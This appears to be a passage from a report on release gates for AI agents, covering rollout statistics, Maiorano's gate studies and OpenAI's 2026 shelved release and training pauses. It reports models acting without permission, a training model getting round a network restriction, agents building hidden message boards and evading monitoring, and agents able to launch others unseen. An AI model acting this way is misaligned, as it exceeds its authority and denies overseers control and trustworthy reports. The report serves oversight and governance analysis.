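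| Stage | Sessions with B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers for one week | 23 | 21% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% for two weeks | 460 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| 50% for four weeks | 4,600 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 37% |
| Everyone for three months | 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Two weeks of a 10% rollout with no observed failures are good evidence against a failure that affects one session in 100, but almost no evidence against one that affects one in 10,000. If monitoring catches only half the cases, the team needs 60,000 sessions instead of 30,000 for the same chance of detecting the rarer failure. Some failures also take time to surface. A customer may not notice a missing refund until her next card statement, so a one-week stage could end before anyone complains.

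The retailer should assign customers to A or B at random and compare the two over the same days. Otherwise, a postal strike during B's first week could look like a fault in B. Each customer should stay with one version, because she may write more than once about the same refund.

The team should also decide beforehand what will stop the rollout. One payment to an unidentified person should be enough to stop it. For more common failures, the rule has to allow for chance and for forecast error, which was typically about 1.5-fold in OpenAI's study. Suppose the retailer forecasts 24 false announcements in 10,000 sessions, or 11 in the 4,600 sessions of the 50% stage. If the true rate is 1.5 times the forecast, the retailer should expect about 17 in that stage. A rule that stops the rollout at 25 would then give a false alarm about 3% of the time.

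### Two studies of release gates

There is little published evidence on how well release gates work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed one gate, which used five measures, through 38 evaluation runs over four weeks. The application was a multi-agent marketing assistant that had more than 20 internal releases in that time.

| Measure | Limit | Results in the 38 runs |
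|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept in research conversations | At least 90% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers that cited evidence when they needed to | At least 80% | 50–100% |

A version that met every limit went forward. One that narrowly missed a limit was held for human review, and one that fell below 70% of a limit was marked for rollback. Of the study's 38 runs, the gate passed 36 and marked the first two for rollback, in which only half the answers that needed evidence cited any. No run was held for review.

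The result could mean that the later versions were good or that the limits were loose. The application had completed about 92% to 95% of its tasks before the study, so it could have dropped 12 percentage points and still met the 80% limit. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so there was no customer experience to help decide between these explanations. Maiorano also applied several simpler gates to the same runs and found that both rejected versions would have passed without the measure for evidence. But this analysis counts a failure as severe because the gate flagged it, so it can't show that the rejections were correct.

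In a separate check, two people judged 60 individual test cases, and their verdicts agreed poorly with the gate's (kappas of 0.17 and 0.00, compared with 0.36 between the two people). This is partly because 16 of the 20 cases the gate rejected were only slow, which the two people could not see. An LLM judge also rejected nine of the 40 cases the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features. The study covers one application, and its test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios during the study, so its scores are not strictly comparable over time.

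The companion study *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tested two deliberately damaged prompts for a system that sorts support tickets. One lacked key safety rules, and the other biased the sorting. Each ran on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets.

| | Original prompt | Without safety rules | With biased sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support: followed policy | 96.7% | 0% | 88.3% |
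| Customer support: sorted correctly | 28.3% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| IT: followed policy | 93.3% | 0% | 91.5% |
| IT: sorted correctly | 38.3% | 40.0% | 37.3% |

The gate rejected all four combinations of prompt and ticket set. The prompt without safety rules sorted slightly more tickets correctly than the original, so a team that looked only at accuracy might have preferred it. This is a good reason to set separate limits. However, a gate can easily catch a prompt that breaks policy on every ticket, so this was not a hard test.

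The biased prompt on IT tickets was a harder case because policy compliance fell by only about one ticket in 60, but it also suggests that the gate may be too sensitive. In the same study, an ordinary prompt's compliance ranged from 94.0% to 96.5% across three samples of 200 IT tickets. A gate that rejects such small drops might also reject an unchanged version, and Maiorano does not report any undamaged candidate passing. The retailer should test its own gate with damaged and unchanged copies of version A to measure how often it misses faults and raises false alarms.

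### OpenAI's shelved release and training pauses

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, and it explained what it had done less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

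OpenAI had been trying to stop its models giving up on difficult tasks. Jain said that making a model persistent can conflict with keeping it within its authority. The refund agent has a milder form of this problem, because an agent that tries harder to complete refunds may also try harder to get round a refused payment.

OpenAI's reasons are public, but none of these reports gives a failure rate, the number of tests or the standard the model had to meet. Readers therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether the already released GPT-6 Astra would have met the same standard. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes its better documents and a favourable benchmark result, but doesn't report whether it stays within its authority more reliably than GPT-6.1.

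OpenAI also paused work on models still in training. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links this pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, and it reviewed workloads individually before letting them resume. It had earlier shown similar caution when restoring limited access to its long-running model.

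OpenAI's new rules expected staff to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation was false. Like a non-inferiority test, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

In the next incident, on 20 September, a research model in training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. That seems much longer than the 30-minute rule allows, unless staff at first thought the alert was false.

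OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause on training and evaluation lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI has since built a control that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The order now takes effect faster, but people still have to decide to give it.

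Before OpenAI resumed frontier AI training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. OpenAI disclosed one of the flaws, which was in a widely used compression tool. The article does not report how many escape attempts the agents made or whether any succeeded after the repairs.

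Restarting an evaluation without evidence of earlier failures can allow them to recur. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes a case from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security staff found agents using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline. The people who led the response did not know about the message board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access. After the evaluations resumed, the agents set up another message board.

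Singh recommends that a safety team with the power to refuse a restart first review findings from both research and security staff, and that the company record the reasons for the decision. The retailer could apply the same rule after a double payment. Besides repairing the refund tool, someone would need to check whether the agent also made double payments in store credit.

OpenAI has begun to describe in advance the evidence it wants. It proposes to build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but it calls them an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines include a threshold for blocking work when models recognise that they are in a test. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier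 AI risk*, published in November, extends the company's account of safeguards to internal use and public release.

### Developers as judges of their own gates

In these cases OpenAI set the standard, ran the main tests and made the decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the procedure for severe risks. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the same people judge what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

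A developer can also change the standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic revision as a common feature of these policies. Revision is sensible when a rule turns out to be wrong, but a company under pressure could use it to approve a model that would otherwise fail. If the retailer changed its margin from 3 points to 10 after seeing B's results, B would pass on the same data.

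Developers do have reasons to apply their gates honestly, since a bad release can drive customers away, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. But we can't tell from one withheld model how many doubtful ones were released. Critics and developers have suggested several outside checks.

Developers can give independent evaluators access to internal models and unpublished information. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with information that the companies had not published. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

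These evaluators still depend on the companies for access. METR's agreement with OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation put the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs out of scope. As Singh notes, METR acknowledged that concern about being invited back had influenced its drafting and redactions, although it stood by its main conclusions. Access also doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a release.

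Audits of safeguards can find faults that the developer missed. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's internal system to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. An audit is much more useful if the auditor also tests the fixes.

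A developer can also publish its forecasts before release. If it keeps its graders unchanged and commits to reporting the real failure rates, it can't easily lower the standard later without outsiders noticing. OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.4, including one for calculator hacking that was far off. But the developer still chooses which failures to forecast, and poor results appear only after customers have the model.

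California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days of discovery. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company aligns its practices with the Californian law and with the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. These reporting duties cover severe incidents and generally begin after something has gone wrong, so they don't replace a release gate.

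The main US federal measures were still proposals in September 2026. Semafor reported growing support for a bipartisan Senate bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing one that would pause AI development. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require independent verification. This could give outsiders more control over releases than incident reporting does, if a failed verification could stop a release.

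The retailer does not develop frontier models, so these laws would not require it to report a wrong refund, though privacy law might require a report if the agent exposed a customer's data. The retailer could still arrange a modest outside check by having its finance department keep the dated copy of the gate, hold back some of the test tasks, and review every exception against the card company's statements.
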